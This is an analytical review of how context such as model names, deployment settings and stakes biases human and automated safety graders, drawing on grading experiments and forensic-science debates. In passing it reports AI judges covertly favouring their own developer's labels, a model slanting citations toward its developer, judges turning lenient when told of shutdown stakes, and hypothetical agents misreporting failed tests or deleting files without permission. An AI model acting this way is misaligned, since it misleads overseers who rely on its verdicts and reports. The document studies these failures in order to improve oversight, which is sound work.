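A simpler test works for most safety grading. A fact is relevant if changing it, while the output stays the same, would change the correct answer to the grader's question. A model's excellent safety record should lower our estimate of the chance that its next output breaks a rule, but it can't change whether the output being graded breaks one. For example, an agent's record can't change whether a command it ran wiped a customer's files.

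The simpler test also avoids a problem with the formula. Models have recognisable writing habits, so a model's name changes how probable a particular text is, both among that model's violations and among its harmless outputs. Taken literally, the formula would count the name as relevant for this reason alone. But a fact should matter to the grader only if it changes the ratio between the two probabilities. If a model uses bullet points equally often in safe and unsafe outputs, knowing about the habit doesn't help the grader tell them apart.

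Even with a definition, people may disagree about particular facts. Gardner, Kelley and colleagues (2019), in *What do forensic analysts consider relevant to their decision making?*, surveyed analysts from several forensic disciplines and found no consensus about what was relevant to their work. They concluded that each discipline has to settle this before it can manage context properly. Safety graders probably disagree at least as much, since different teams write their rubrics for different purposes.

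### How the question changes what is relevant

A grader can usually tell from the prompt and the output whether a text contains dangerous instructions. To judge whether a response was appropriate for a particular user, the grader also needs to know something about who the user was and what the product was for.

Suppose a model answers a question about paracetamol with "Up to 1 gram per dose, no more than four times a day." This is standard advice in a hospital pharmacist's reference tool for adult patients, but in an app for children the person asking may be six years old, and 1 gram is about four times the usual dose at that age. A grader can't tell from the answer alone whether it is safe, so the deployment setting is evidence the grader needs. Without it, the grader has to guess who the user is and will probably assume a healthy adult.

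Now suppose the output is "Give 1 gram every four hours", and the question is whether it recommends more than the adult maximum of 4 grams a day. Six doses a day make 6 grams, so the answer is yes in any setting. But a grader who knows that the tool is for hospital pharmacists may assume that a pharmacist would stop at four doses, and answer no. The setting has only created an expectation that makes the grader read the output more charitably. Whether a pharmacist would catch the mistake matters for a separate question, how much harm the output would do.

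Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, measured how much a safety score can change when the grader has information about the user. They collected answers from three leading models to health and finance questions based on Reddit posts. People with professional experience in those fields wrote profiles of users with low, medium or high vulnerability, considering factors such as debt, chronic illness and isolation. An automated judge, OpenAI's o3, then rated each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for the user in the profile. The answers typically scored 5 ("safe") for the generic user, 5 to 6 for users with low vulnerability and 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users.

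This is good evidence that the missing context changes verdicts, but weaker evidence that it improves them, because Kempermann and colleagues did not validate the judge's scores against human experts. A judge that reads about someone's debts and illness may mark down any advice, even advice that suits that person. The researchers could have tested for this by including answers that are equally safe for everybody. If those scores had also fallen with the context added, at least part of the drop would have come from the judge's expectations.

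In a second experiment, the researchers added up to five facts about the user to the prompt. They chose either the facts users said they would be most likely to mention or the facts professionals considered most relevant to safety. Neither choice fully closed the gap between the two kinds of score, so graders can't rely on realistic prompts to supply everything they need to know about the user.

The models in the first experiment never saw the profiles, so it may also be unfair to judge them by what the profiles contain. If a user never mentions their kidney disease, a model may give advice that is dangerous for them without doing anything wrong. A team should show graders the profile if it wants to know how much harm an answer could do, but only the information the model had if it wants to know whether the model behaved well. Graders who see only that information can still fault the model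 for not asking an obvious question.

The grader also needs the safety policy, since it defines "unsafe". Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, give the example of a request about alcohol, which is unsafe by the standards of many Arabic-speaking countries and ordinary elsewhere. They divide a safety verdict into two steps, in which the judge first works out what the text is about and how severe it is, and then applies the policy.

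In a test of the first step, 13 automated judges received 194 prompts built around slang and events from after July 2024, with and without an explanation of the unfamiliar terms. The explanations raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed violations and false alarms. Explanations that belonged to other prompts made no notable difference. So relevant context helped, at least where the judges lacked the knowledge.

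The judges were much worse at the second step. When the researchers changed the policy, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on a multilingual set of prompts, though the new policies required changing more than 15%. The researchers then removed every mention of safety and asked the judges to sort the same prompts into class 1 and class 2 under the same rules. The judges now changed more than twice as many verdicts. The word "unsafe" seems to have triggered standards from their training that competed with the written policy. Hiding that this was a safety task helped them follow the policy. The experiment doesn't show whether human graders also fall back on their own standards.

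### Sorting the grader's file

The table lists twelve items that a grader might see, with ratings for the three LSU-E criteria of relevance, objectivity and biasing power. Relevance has a separate rating for each of the two questions above. The ratings are rough judgements about a typical case, and a team with a different question would need to redo them.

| Item | Relevant to "Does this text contain dangerous instructions?" | Relevant to "Was this response appropriate for this user?" | Objectivity | Biasing power |
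|---|---|---|---|---|
| User prompt | Often | Yes | High | Medium |
| System prompt (standing instructions to the model) | Rarely | Yes | High | Medium |
| Deployment setting | No | Yes | Medium | High |
| Tools available | No | Sometimes | High | Low |
| Model name | No | No | Low | High |
| Developer | No | No | Low | High |
| Benchmark category | No | No | Medium | Medium |
| Reference answer | Sometimes | Sometimes | Medium | High |
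| Earlier scores | No | No | Low | High |
| Study's hypothesis | No | No | Low | High |
| Consequences of the verdict | No | No | Low | High |
| Model's visible reasoning | Rarely | Rarely | Low | High |

A team can hide the model's name, the developer, earlier scores, the hypothesis and the consequences of the verdict without losing anything, because none of them changes the correct answer to either question. A model's name is a plain fact, but it rates low for objectivity because one grader may associate it with caution and another with recklessness. The consequences of the verdict are its effects on the model or its developer, such as a delayed release. They don't include the harm an output could do to a user, which graders have to assess under many rubrics.

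A grader needs the list of tools most when the model acts as an agent. Suppose an agent writes that it has emailed a confidential report to a client. The statement is false if the agent had no email tool, but if it had one, it may really have disclosed the report.

A benchmark category, such as "cyberattack", is the test designers' judgment of what a prompt is about. Graders rarely need the label itself. If each category has its own rubric, they need the rubric, though it will often reveal the category.

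Whether to hide the reference answer is less clear. A grader who isn't a chemist may need one to tell whether a set of instructions would work, but it also shows what the designers expected. The grader can study the output before seeing the reference answer, just as a forensic examiner can study the evidence before seeing a suspect's reference sample.

Visible reasoning is the text that some models produce before their final answer. A grader assessing what the user received doesn't need this text unless the user could see it. It may be the best evidence available when the grader has to decide whether the model deliberately misled the user. But the reasoning can also make poor conduct look well motivated, so a grader should judge the answer before reading the reasoning.

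### Counting the same fact twice

Some facts, such as a model's safety record, fail the relevance test even though they would make a grader more accurate. If a model rarely breaks the rules, a grader who can't decide about an ambiguous output will usually be right to guess "safe". The legal scholar David Kaye (2015), in *More on Task Relevance in Forensic Tests*, compares this to how statisticians often prefer a biased estimator because it tends to be closer to the true value when data are limited. It therefore seems odd to hide the record from graders, since that would make them less accurate.

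The reason is that somebody else will combine the verdict with other evidence and may count the same fact twice, like the jury that heard about the mother's boyfriend. In an example from Gebharter and Sikorski, a fingerprint examiner finds a borderline match, then hears that a colleague's DNA test found none. DNA is generally more reliable, so the examiner reports "no match". This makes the examiner more likely to be right, but the court now has two results pointing to innocence and doesn't know that one depends on the other. If the suspect is guilty, the court may acquit when it would otherwise have asked for more tests.

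The effect on a safety evaluation can be large. Suppose a grader reads the log of an agent that reported a failed software test as passed, and has to judge whether the agent knew the report was false. Earlier investigations found a deliberate false report in one in ten comparable logs from this model, so the prior odds of a violation are 1:9. This log contains a suspicious passage that is three times as likely to appear after a deliberate false report as after an honest mistake. That makes the likelihood ratio 3, and the correct odds are

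1:9 × 3 = 3:9 = 1:3, or 25%.

The grader knows the model's record, does this calculation and reports odds of 1:3. The manager who reads the report also knows the record. The manager takes the grader's figure as a measure of what the log alone shows, in other words as a likelihood ratio of 1/3, and applies the prior again:

1:9 × 1/3 = 1:27, or about 3.6%.

In a thousand logs like this one, the manager would expect about 36 violations when there are 250. The suspicious passage should have raised the probability of a violation from 10% to 25%, but because of the error, the manager now thinks a violation is less likely than before anyone read the log. If the grader had ignored the record and reported only the likelihood ratio of 3, the manager would have reached the right answer.

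Graders usually report "safe" or "unsafe" rather than odds, which makes double counting harder to notice. Readers can't tell whether the verdict rests mostly on the log or on the model's reputation. These verdicts may then become part of the model's record and make the next grader more lenient. Dror suspects a similar loop behind the homicide rulings in Black children's deaths.

Using irrelevant facts also makes it hard to test whether a grading method works. Kaye describes a study that compared microscopic hair examinations with DNA tests. The examinations appeared to have some value, but the examiners had not been masked, so some of their success may have come from other things they knew about the cases. Similarly, graders who know the models' names may agree well with later investigations because they know which models tend to misbehave. They would then do much worse, without warning to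 the team, on a new model with no reputation.

Hiding irrelevant facts doesn't prevent all double counting, because the reader may also know the relevant ones. In Gebharter and Sikorski's example of the contaminated DNA sample, the formal rule lets the examiner allow for the contamination, but a court that hears about it separately may discount the DNA evidence a second time. For readers who treat such information as independent of the expert's findings, Gebharter and Sikorski propose a different rule, under which experts consider only additional information that the reader won't have. They acknowledge that this can make an expert's analysis less reliable. The rule would be absurd in the paracetamol case, because the manager knows that the app is for children, so the graders would have to judge the dose without knowing that.

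Their analysis also suggests a better solution for that case. The examiner should use the information if the court understands that the examiner has already allowed for the contamination, because the court then has no reason to allow for it again. An evaluation team can get the same benefit by recording beside each verdict which facts the grader knew.

### The case for showing context

Double counting requires a second person who combines the verdict with other evidence, and there isn't always one. According to Baker, more than 90% of the sudden, unexpected or suspicious deaths that forensic pathologists autopsy and certify are not criminal cases. Families and public health agencies need the most accurate classification possible, and usually no jury will weigh the history separately. Baker considers that history the basis of diagnosis and argues that the best protection against bias is to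 make medical examiners independent of police and prosecutors. Independence would reduce the pressure to reach a convenient answer, but it wouldn't stop an examiner's expectations from affecting an ambiguous case.

The argument applies to some safety graders. Hiding useful background may only cause more mistakes if a grader's verdict immediately decides whether a user receives an answer and nobody reviews it. But if the verdict goes into a report that managers will read alongside the model's record, it is more useful when that record hasn't already influenced it.

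Context can also replace a grader's personal assumptions with a shared standard. *CoBia* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and Diesner, 2025) tested whether models would go along with prejudiced claims about social groups after the researchers planted one in the conversation. Four graduate students each judged 300 outputs. The researchers told them which group each output concerned and which biased opinion was being tested, to reduce the influence of the students' own beliefs. Judging whether an output agrees with a stated opinion is easier than judging whether it is prejudiced, because people disagree about what counts as prejudice. The students may also have needed this information to follow the outputs, since the final question often referred to the group as "them" and to the trait by its number in a list.

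However, the opinion also told the students what the researchers were looking for, and someone who has just read a prejudiced claim may be quicker to read a neutral description as agreeing with it. Nikeghbal and colleagues did not report a comparison with graders who hadn't seen the opinion, so the study can't show whether the benefit outweighed the priming. A team could try to keep the benefit and avoid the priming by asking graders to write down what the output claims about the group before they see the opinion.

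The biased opinion is both relevant and biasing, and Kaye notes that the Commission took no position on facts like this. Kaye suggests weighing how much such a fact contributes against how much it could distort the judgement, which is similar to Dror's rough rule. The deployment setting often contributes too much to hide, but the grader doesn't need it at the start. In the paracetamol case, a grader could first record that the dose is safe for adults and dangerous for young children, and only then learn who uses the app. The setting would still determine the final verdict, but it could no longer influence the grader's judgement of the dose.

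## Does knowing which model wrote an output change its grade?

Graders don't need to know which model wrote an output, but how much a team gains by hiding the name depends on how much the name changes grades. Most of the experiments below tested automated judges, and the human graders were members of the public.

### What a product page did to users' ratings

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 American crowdworkers each work with one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. Participants first read a web page that gave a model's name, release year, and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page was accurate for a third of them. Another third, the "oversold" group, read about a better model from the same family, so someone using GPT-3.5 might think it was GPT-5. The rest, the "undersold"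 group, read about a weaker model than the one they used.

Before using the model, participants rated its intelligence from 1 to 7. The average was 5.46 in the oversold group, 5.33 in the group with an accurate page and 4.79 in the undersold group. Most of the gap therefore came from the unflattering descriptions. These ratings are expectations, since nobody had yet seen the model do anything. (One sentence in the paper puts this survey before the web page, which would make the gap an accident. The rest of the paper treats the ratings as reactions to the page, and chance would rarely produce so large a difference between randomly assigned groups.)

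Participants then did three tasks with the model: recreating a target image, writing a message to go with a job application, and inventing funny acronyms. Afterwards the oversold group lowered its ratings and the undersold group raised them, but the gap didn't close completely. The oversold group had worse models on average, because only a weak or middling model can be oversold and only a middling or strong one can be undersold. If ratings had followed quality, the undersold group's ratings would have ended up higher.

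An automated judge's scores for the finished work depended on which model people actually used, not on what they had read about it. Changes in people's own ratings depended mainly on whether the model had met their expectations and how confident they felt working with it. Morabito and colleagues conclude that any evaluation based on users' judgement should either hide the model's identity or measure what users expected.

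A safety grader reads a finished output and answers a narrow question about it, usually with written criteria. The participants instead gave a general impression of a tool, without a rubric, after a long session in which their own effort affected the results. A page of capability scores is also a much stronger hint than a name in a spreadsheet. The descriptions changed how people worked mainly in the acronym task, which had no fixed standard of success, so a name may matter more when a rubric is vague. But everyone did that task last, so the effect may instead have grown over the session.

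### Identical text under different labels

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to grading in *Label Over Logic?*. They asked 505 American adults to rate the logic of 32 comments on news articles from 1 to 5. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional. Each participant saw either one description of who had written the comments or no description. People had actually written all of them with help from AI.

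| Label that participants saw | Average rating of flawed comments |
|---|---|
| Written by a human | 3.35 |
| Written by a human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| None | 2.40 |
| Written by AI | 2.53 |
| Written by AI with human assistance | 2.59 |

Sound comments averaged 3.84 and scored about the same under every label. A fallacy therefore lowered a comment's score by about 1.4 points when there was no label, but by only about 0.5 when participants thought a human had written the comment. Participants who saw either of the first two labels also finished about three minutes sooner than the others and were just as confident. They may have read less critically because they trusted the author. The AI label made little difference compared with no label.

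The labels strongly affected comments with a flaw to catch but barely affected those without one. This pattern would be worrying in safety grading, because if a trusted developer's name works the same way, graders who see it will miss violations. A team that checked its graders only on plainly safe outputs would not notice the problem.

Labels don't always have such a large effect. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), 500 people rated advice written by a person or a language model, under labels that could be true or false. Advice labelled as AI-written scored 3.08 for emotional empathy, against 3.41 for advice labelled as human-written, a small difference by the usual standards. The real author made a bigger difference to quality ratings, which averaged 4.05 for the language model's advice and 3.46 for the human advice, whatever the label.

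Nahar and colleagues also gave the comments to three automated judges, whose ratings stayed largely stable and did not differ significantly between any two labels. However, *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people and automated judges both placed more trust in identical content when it was labeled as written by a human. The results may differ because one experiment tested judgments of logic and the other tested judgments of trustworthiness. A judge that ignores labels in one task may not ignore them in another.

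None of these experiments was about safety. Safety graders usually know that a model wrote the output, and the labels they see are the names of models and developers. The experiments with those labels used automated judges.

### A spreadsheet with shuffled names

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model's own preferences affect its answers when the user wouldn't want them to. In one experiment, they had Claude Haiku 4.5 answer each question four times. They put the answers in a spreadsheet and randomly gave each of the four a different label: claude-opus-3, claude-haiku-3.5, gpt-4o or gpt-4o-mini. An automated judge then picked the best answer to each question.

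The four answers differed in quality. In one example, one of the four proofs added an assumption that was not in the problem. But because the labels were shuffled, each label had the same chance of being attached to the best answer, and a judge that ignored the labels would pick each one 25% of the time.

The three judges were agents that opened the file and saved their choices themselves. They were Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.7; Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.4; and an agent running a model from the Chinese developer Qwen. Each judged 2,500 questions from a set of everyday requests and 2,500 from a set of undergraduate mathematical proofs.

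All three favoured the labels of the two more capable models, claude-opus-3 and gpt-4o. On the proofs, Claude Code picked claude-opus-3 37% of the time and gpt-4o 26%. The two smaller models together got the other 37%, when an even split would have given them 50%. The judges also showed signs of favouring their own developer. On everyday requests, Claude Code preferred claude-opus-3 to gpt-4o, and Codex preferred gpt-4o to claude-opus-3. On the proofs, Codex picked claude-opus-3 and gpt-4o equally often, though it preferred gpt-4o-mini to claude-haiku-3.5.

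A judge might favour its own developer's label only because it rates that developer's models more highly. To test this, Betley and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 rate how well each labelled model would do. For everyday requests, Claude Opus 4.7 rated gpt-4o above claude-opus-3 but had picked claude-opus-3 more often. GPT-5.4 showed the opposite mismatch. Expected ability doesn't seem to fully explain the judges' preferences. But the Qwen judge also favoured Anthropic's labels, although none of the labels belonged to its developer, so a label can evidently help for reasons other than a judge favouring its own developer.

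The 37% shows that the label affected the judge's choices, but not how many safe-or-unsafe verdicts it would have reversed. The judge had to pick one of four answers by the same model, many of which were probably close in quality. A label can settle a near-tie without being strong enough to make a dangerous output look safe.

### Why removing the label works better than asking for fairness

Betley and colleagues then tried two instructions on the everyday requests. The soft version told the judge to load only the columns "appropriate for a fair, objective assessment of answer quality". The strict version told it to load only the question and answer columns. The soft instruction removed the bias from Claude Code but not from Codex, while the strict one removed it from both.

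The soft instruction let the judge decide whether a fair assessment needed the model's name. Codex's choices still followed the labels, so it had presumably loaded them. Once a name is in a language model's context, it can affect everything the model writes afterwards, and no instruction can remove it. Betley and colleagues cite earlier work in which models remained biased by information they were told to ignore. Dror similarly argues that forensic examiners can't suppress a bias by trying. Even the strict instruction works only if the judge obeys it. A team can avoid that risk by deleting the column before the judge opens the file.

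The judges' comments did not reveal the bias, which the researchers found only by shuffling the labels and counting the choices. Another automated judge checked the visible text from 1,500 grading sessions and found none that mentioned using the labels or being biased by them. In one closing message, Claude Code listed the four supposed authors without saying whether their names had mattered. The researchers didn't check the judges' reasoning or the commands they ran, which might have revealed more.

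Another experiment in the same paper suggests how a name can influence a judgement without leaving an obvious trace. A user deciding whether to leave an interesting job for a better-paid but duller one asked for research on how much interesting work matters. One relevant paper argues that employees can reshape their jobs to make them more meaningful, which makes the duller job look less bad. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, cited this paper in 50% of its answers when the duller job was at Anthropic, and in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic, though each citation was defensible on its own. A grader who quotes passages to support a verdict could be selective in the same way.

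### Separating the label from the author

A model acting as judge may give high marks to outputs that carry its own name because of the name, because it recognises its own style, or because the outputs are better. Researchers can isolate the effect of the name by attaching false labels.

In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write ten blog posts, one per title. The same three models then judged all 30 posts with no labels, with true labels and with two sets of false labels. The name "Claude" raised scores and the name "Gemini" lowered them, regardless of which model had written the post. Claude voted for its own posts 46.7% of the time without labels and 60% with true labels, but only 18.5% when they were labeled as Gemini's. Gemini also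 marked down posts labeled with its own name, so self-preference alone doesn't explain the effect.

False labels shifted votes for the best post by up to 50 percentage points, but shifted scores for qualities such as coherence by at most 12. A vote can magnify a small preference, because a post that seems slightly better than its rivals gets the whole vote. The study used only ten titles, so a few unusual posts could have skewed the results, and Saraf and colleagues report no significance tests.

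Real model names also carry reputations, which makes it hard to tell whether a judge is responding to its own authorship or to the author's reputation. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by labeling each item only as the judge's own work or as another language model's. It also avoided differences in writing style by having each of ten models choose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 ready-made sentences. The judges rated these selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence.

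For each judge, the researchers paired its own selections with other models' selections that it had rated almost equally without author labels. The judge then rated every selection again, three times under each label. Labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score by an average of 0.43 points compared with labeling it as another model's. The true author made a difference of only 0.02 points, which was not significant. This mainly confirms that the matching worked, since the researchers had chosen pairs with similar scores.

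All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label than under the "other" label, but the labels changed their scores in different ways. Six judges raised their scores under "own" and lowered them under "other". Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them. Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores under both labels, but more under "other". A team that wanted to correct for the label afterwards would therefore need a different correction for each judge.

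The earlier round, without labels, is the better test of whether judges favour their own work when they aren't told whose it is. Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores, with the largest difference, 1.09 points, coming from Kimi K2.6. But nearly all the other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly, so its preference may have reflected their quality. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, a preference of 0.18 points remained. It fell to 0.003 when they excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same few scores. Excluding judges can bias a result, but a second analysis that kept all ten and let the preference vary between them also found no significant self-preference on average.

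Chae and colleagues repeated the labelling experiment on research proposals that another model had rewritten in a uniform style. On a 10-point scale, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 and novelty scores by 0.24, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. On a safety rubric with several criteria, a total score could therefore hide label effects that partly cancel out.

### Seven judges and 36 tests

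Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, compared anonymous and named grading. Three models answered 58 questions, half of them factual and half about politics or preferences. Seven automated judges scored the stored answers twice, once without the name of the model that wrote them and once with it, and no judge scored its own answers. Pardasani and Singh concluded that names matter little for factual questions but significantly for geopolitically sensitive ones. They proposed locking in each score before revealing the name.

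Their data are too weak to support this conclusion. The two main tables list 36 combinations of judge, author and question type, each with its own significance test and no correction for the number of tests. Three results fall below the usual threshold of p = 0.05. If names had no effect, 36 × 0.05 = 1.8 results would still fall below it on average, and three or more would do so about a quarter of the time if the tests were independent. A standard correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05 ÷ 36 = 0.0014. The smallest p-value in the tables is 0.0042, so none would pass.

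Several of the most striking findings come from even smaller groups of questions. The judge GLM 5.1, for example, changed its scores for the Indian model Sarvam M by 7 points on questions about the semiconductor trade conflict (p = 0.0249). Pardasani and Singh tested such subcategories first and later merged some of them, and each regrouping makes it more likely that some result will look significant by chance.

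Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. The paper's formula subtracts the named score from the anonymous one, so a positive gap should mean that the name lowered the score, but Pardasani and Singh describe positive gaps as increases. They call the work a pilot and recommend larger samples that would allow for proper corrections. The pilot is not good evidence that names affect scores or that they don't.

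### Judges that didn't favour their own developer

Some evaluation teams use a judge from the same developer as one of the models they are testing, and a few have checked whether it is lenient toward that model. *REALITYTEST* (2026), a UK AISI benchmark of whether models admit to being AI when asked, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its judge and compared its verdicts with human labels on 305 responses from five models. The comparison used Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Kappa was 0.925 for Claude Opus 4.6, the only Anthropic model in the comparison, and between 0.725 and 1.000 for the others. The judge was about as reliable on its own developer's model as on most of the others, but kappa doesn't show whether the few disagreements were lenient or harsh.

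*Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured leniency directly. Its judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, marked answers to puzzles that people find easy and models find hard. Among incorrect text answers, it wrongly passed 0 of 8 from Google's models (0%) and 2 of 33 from other developers' models (6.1%). Among incorrect generated images, it wrongly passed 1 of 15 (6.7%) and 3 of 20 (15%), respectively. If anything, the judge was stricter with its own developer's models, but the samples were so small that one more mistake on a Google text answer would have raised that rate from 0% to 12.5%.

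Betley and colleagues also found that self-preference varies by developer. In their experiments on career advice and forecasts about the AI industry, Claude models leaned towards Anthropic, GPT models did not consistently lean towards OpenAI, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google.

The two benchmark checks don't contradict the experiments with labels, because neither judge's instructions named the model that had written the answer. They are closer to the first round of Chae and colleagues' study, where judges also had no labels and self-preference largely disappeared after adjustment. The benchmark judges also had clearer standards, which left less room for subjective judgment. One sorted responses into three defined categories, and the other had detailed reference answers.

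### What applies to human safety graders

The method carries over best. A team can show human graders the same outputs under different, randomly assigned names and calculate the verdict shift, which is the change in the share of unsafe verdicts when only the context changes. If graders mark 40 of 200 outputs unsafe under a trusted developer's name and 52 of the same 200 unsafe under a distrusted one, the verdict shift is 6 percentage points, from 20% to 26%. None of the experiments above measured the verdict shift for trained human graders.

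Automated judges and people responded very differently to the same labels in Nahar and colleagues' study, so a shift of 0.43 points in one is weak evidence of the effect's size in the other. The distinction between "own" and "other" work has no direct equivalent for an outside contractor who grades models. It may have a rough one for a developer's employees grading their own company's model, though loyalty or professional caution could raise or lower their grades.

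Reputation is more likely to matter to both. People know which developers are known for caution, and the crowdworkers' first ratings show that a description alone can change what someone expects of a model. Adding a fixed amount to the scores can't correct for this, because reputations differ between graders and change over time. The low standing of Gemini's name among three judges in 2025 wouldn't help predict how human graders would treat it now.

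A human grader who has marked ten outputs from one model as unsafe will probably expect the eleventh to be unsafe too, whereas an automated judge can start each output in a fresh session. Replacing the model's name with a fixed code such as "Model C" doesn't prevent this, because the grader can still learn what to expect from Model C. Each output should have a different code.

Masking also has to happen earlier for human graders. A team that finds a model's name in an automated judge's file can delete it and run the judge again. But a human grader who has seen the name can't forget it, so the team would need a new grader. Asking graders whether the name influenced them isn't enough, because they may not know.

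A team needn't measure how much model names shift verdicts before hiding them. Krane and colleagues' argument for acting before measuring is strong here, because hiding a name takes almost no effort.

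## Does knowing the deployment setting or the stakes change a safety verdict?

Graders often know more about a case than which model produced the output. Suppose an agent deletes a folder it had no permission to touch. The grader may know the deployment setting, which in this case is a hospital's records office. The grader may also know that one more failure will delay the model's release, a consequence of the verdict that researchers call the stakes. The grader may even know whether the folder belonged to a real hospital or to a test that engineers built to look like one.

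Graders can often legitimately use the deployment setting as evidence, as with the paracetamol dose, but not the stakes. Whether the case was a test affects how much harm the agent did, but not whether it broke the rule. Most of the direct evidence is about the stakes and comes from automated judges.

### A notice about the model's future

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, had three automated judges grade the same 1,520 outputs under four sets of instructions. The baseline instruction was only "You are a helpful AI assistant." The other three each added a short notice of one consequence of the scores: models with consistently low scores would be retrained, models with consistently low safety scores would be shut down permanently, or models with consistently high safety scores would be deployed to millions of users.

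The four kinds of output were safe answers, borderline answers, refusals and overtly harmful answers. For a question about household chemicals, for instance, the safe answer warns readers never to store bleach with ammonia and tells them whom to call after an accident. The borderline answer explains which mixtures give off toxic vapour and that higher concentrations react faster, but leaves out the precautions. The prompts came from two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard, and from MT-Bench, a set of ordinary questions.

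To measure the effect of a notice, Gupta and colleagues used the verdict shift, ΔV. Each verdict v counts as 1 if it is "unsafe" and 0 if it is "safe". For N outputs,

ΔV = (100 / N) × Σ (v with the notice − v without it)

Both conditions use the same outputs, so a negative shift means the judge became more lenient. Changes in opposite directions cancel out. If 20 of 150 outputs go from unsafe to safe and 5 go the other way, the shift is (100 / 150) × (5 − 20) = −10 percentage points, even though 25 verdicts changed.

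The researchers most emphasise the shift in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a judge that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It marked 33.1% of the borderline HarmBench answers unsafe without a notice, and 23.3% with the notice about deployment to millions of users. This is a verdict shift of −9.8 percentage points, or about 30% fewer outputs flagged. If a developer held back any model with more than 30% unsafe verdicts on such a set, the notice alone would have reversed the decision.

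Most shifts were much smaller. The table gives averages calculated from the paper's detailed results. Each average covers nine shifts, one for each combination of judge and notice.

| Kind of output | HarmBench: average shift in points (range) | WildGuard: average shift in points (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline | −5.9 (−9.8 to −2.3) | −1.3 (−6.5 to +2.4) |
| Overtly harmful | −2.2 (−5.3 to +2.7) | −0.8 (−4.2 to +2.0) |
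| Safe | −2.0 (−3.9 to +1.4) | +0.2 (−2.7 to +2.9) |
| Refusal | −0.6 (−1.3 to 0) | 0.0 (−1.3 to +2.5) |

The judges marked at most 2.1% of refusals unsafe at baseline, so that rate could hardly fall. The baseline rates for overtly harmful answers were between 69% and 96%, so they could have fallen a lot, but they shifted in both directions. Only the borderline HarmBench answers showed a large and consistent effect.

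A more lenient judge makes fewer mistakes if the answers it stops flagging are safe. The borderline answers were ambiguous by design, so nobody can say how many of the 33.1% were correct. The −9.8 shows that something other than the output influenced the verdicts, which is a problem for a grader even if the new verdicts are better.

The experiment varied only the stakes. Even the "deployment" notice described where the model might go next, not where it was working when it produced the output. Gupta and colleagues also didn't vary whether the outputs came from a test or from real use. A clean experiment on the setting would need a question whose answer doesn't depend on the setting, such as whether a recommended dose exceeds 4 grams a day.

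### Did the stakes cause the leniency?

Gupta and colleagues base their general conclusion on 72 shifts from the two safety benchmarks. They report that 58 of the 72 were zero or negative, which would be very unlikely if each shift were a coin toss. Their tables show 56, of which 46 are negative and 10 are zero. The other 16 shifts are positive. The zeros are not evidence of leniency, and six of them come from a judge that had already marked no refusals unsafe, so its rate couldn't fall.

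Without the zeros, 46 of 62 shifts were negative, which would still be very unlikely if the shifts were independent coin tosses, but they aren't independent. The three notices share a baseline, so if a judge was strict in its baseline run, all three shifts would come out negative. The three judges also graded the same outputs. The pattern comes mostly from HarmBench, where 30 shifts were negative and 3 positive. On WildGuard, 16 were negative and 13 positive. The average shift across the whole table is about −1.6 points. The researchers report averages for each judge and notice ranging from −2.2 to −3.5, but the averages calculated from their detailed results range from −0.3 to −2.6.

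A more basic problem is that the baseline contained no notice, so any extra paragraph headed "IMPORTANT CONTEXT" might have changed the verdicts, whatever it said. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) cites work in which formatting changes alone moved accuracy by up to 76 points in evaluations of language models. In the study by Alloula and colleagues, however, the irrelevant explanations barely affected the judges, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Gupta and colleagues could have settled the question by adding a fourth notice of the same length about something harmless, such as the date of the evaluation.

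The judges also received no definition of "unsafe", and the results on MT-Bench suggest that this mattered. Its questions are harmless, so refusing to answer them is unhelpful but hardly dangerous. At baseline, Qwen2.5-72B marked 77% of these refusals unsafe and DeepSeek-V3 marked 55%, so both seem to have used the word partly to mean "bad". The notices raised these rates by up to 11.3 points, whereas leniency toward the model would have lowered them. The notices mentioned a safety audit, a safety programme or safety scores, which may simply have changed how the judges interpreted the question.

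Gupta and colleagues expected the deployment notice to make judges stricter, since an unsafe model would reach millions of people. Judges became more lenient instead, which they call a paradox, and they suggest that training has made models avoid conflict. The result would be less surprising if judges favour whatever is good for the model they are grading, because a high score helps that model under all three notices. The MT-Bench refusals count against that explanation too, so the cause remains unclear.

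The paper's most alarming claim is that this bias doesn't show in the judge's written reasoning. A program searched DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for terms such as "retrain", "consequence", "production" and "permanently", and found none in 4,560 judgements. A keyword search would miss a judge that wrote about the model "being taken offline". The complete absence of matches is also suspicious, because a model that reasons about thousands of harmful texts should mention consequences or production fairly often, if only the consequences of a poisoning or the production of a drug. Perhaps the search didn't work, or the saved files didn't contain the reasoning. The detailed tables also account for only about 3,460 of the 4,560 judgements. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether reading a judge's reasoning would reveal the bias.

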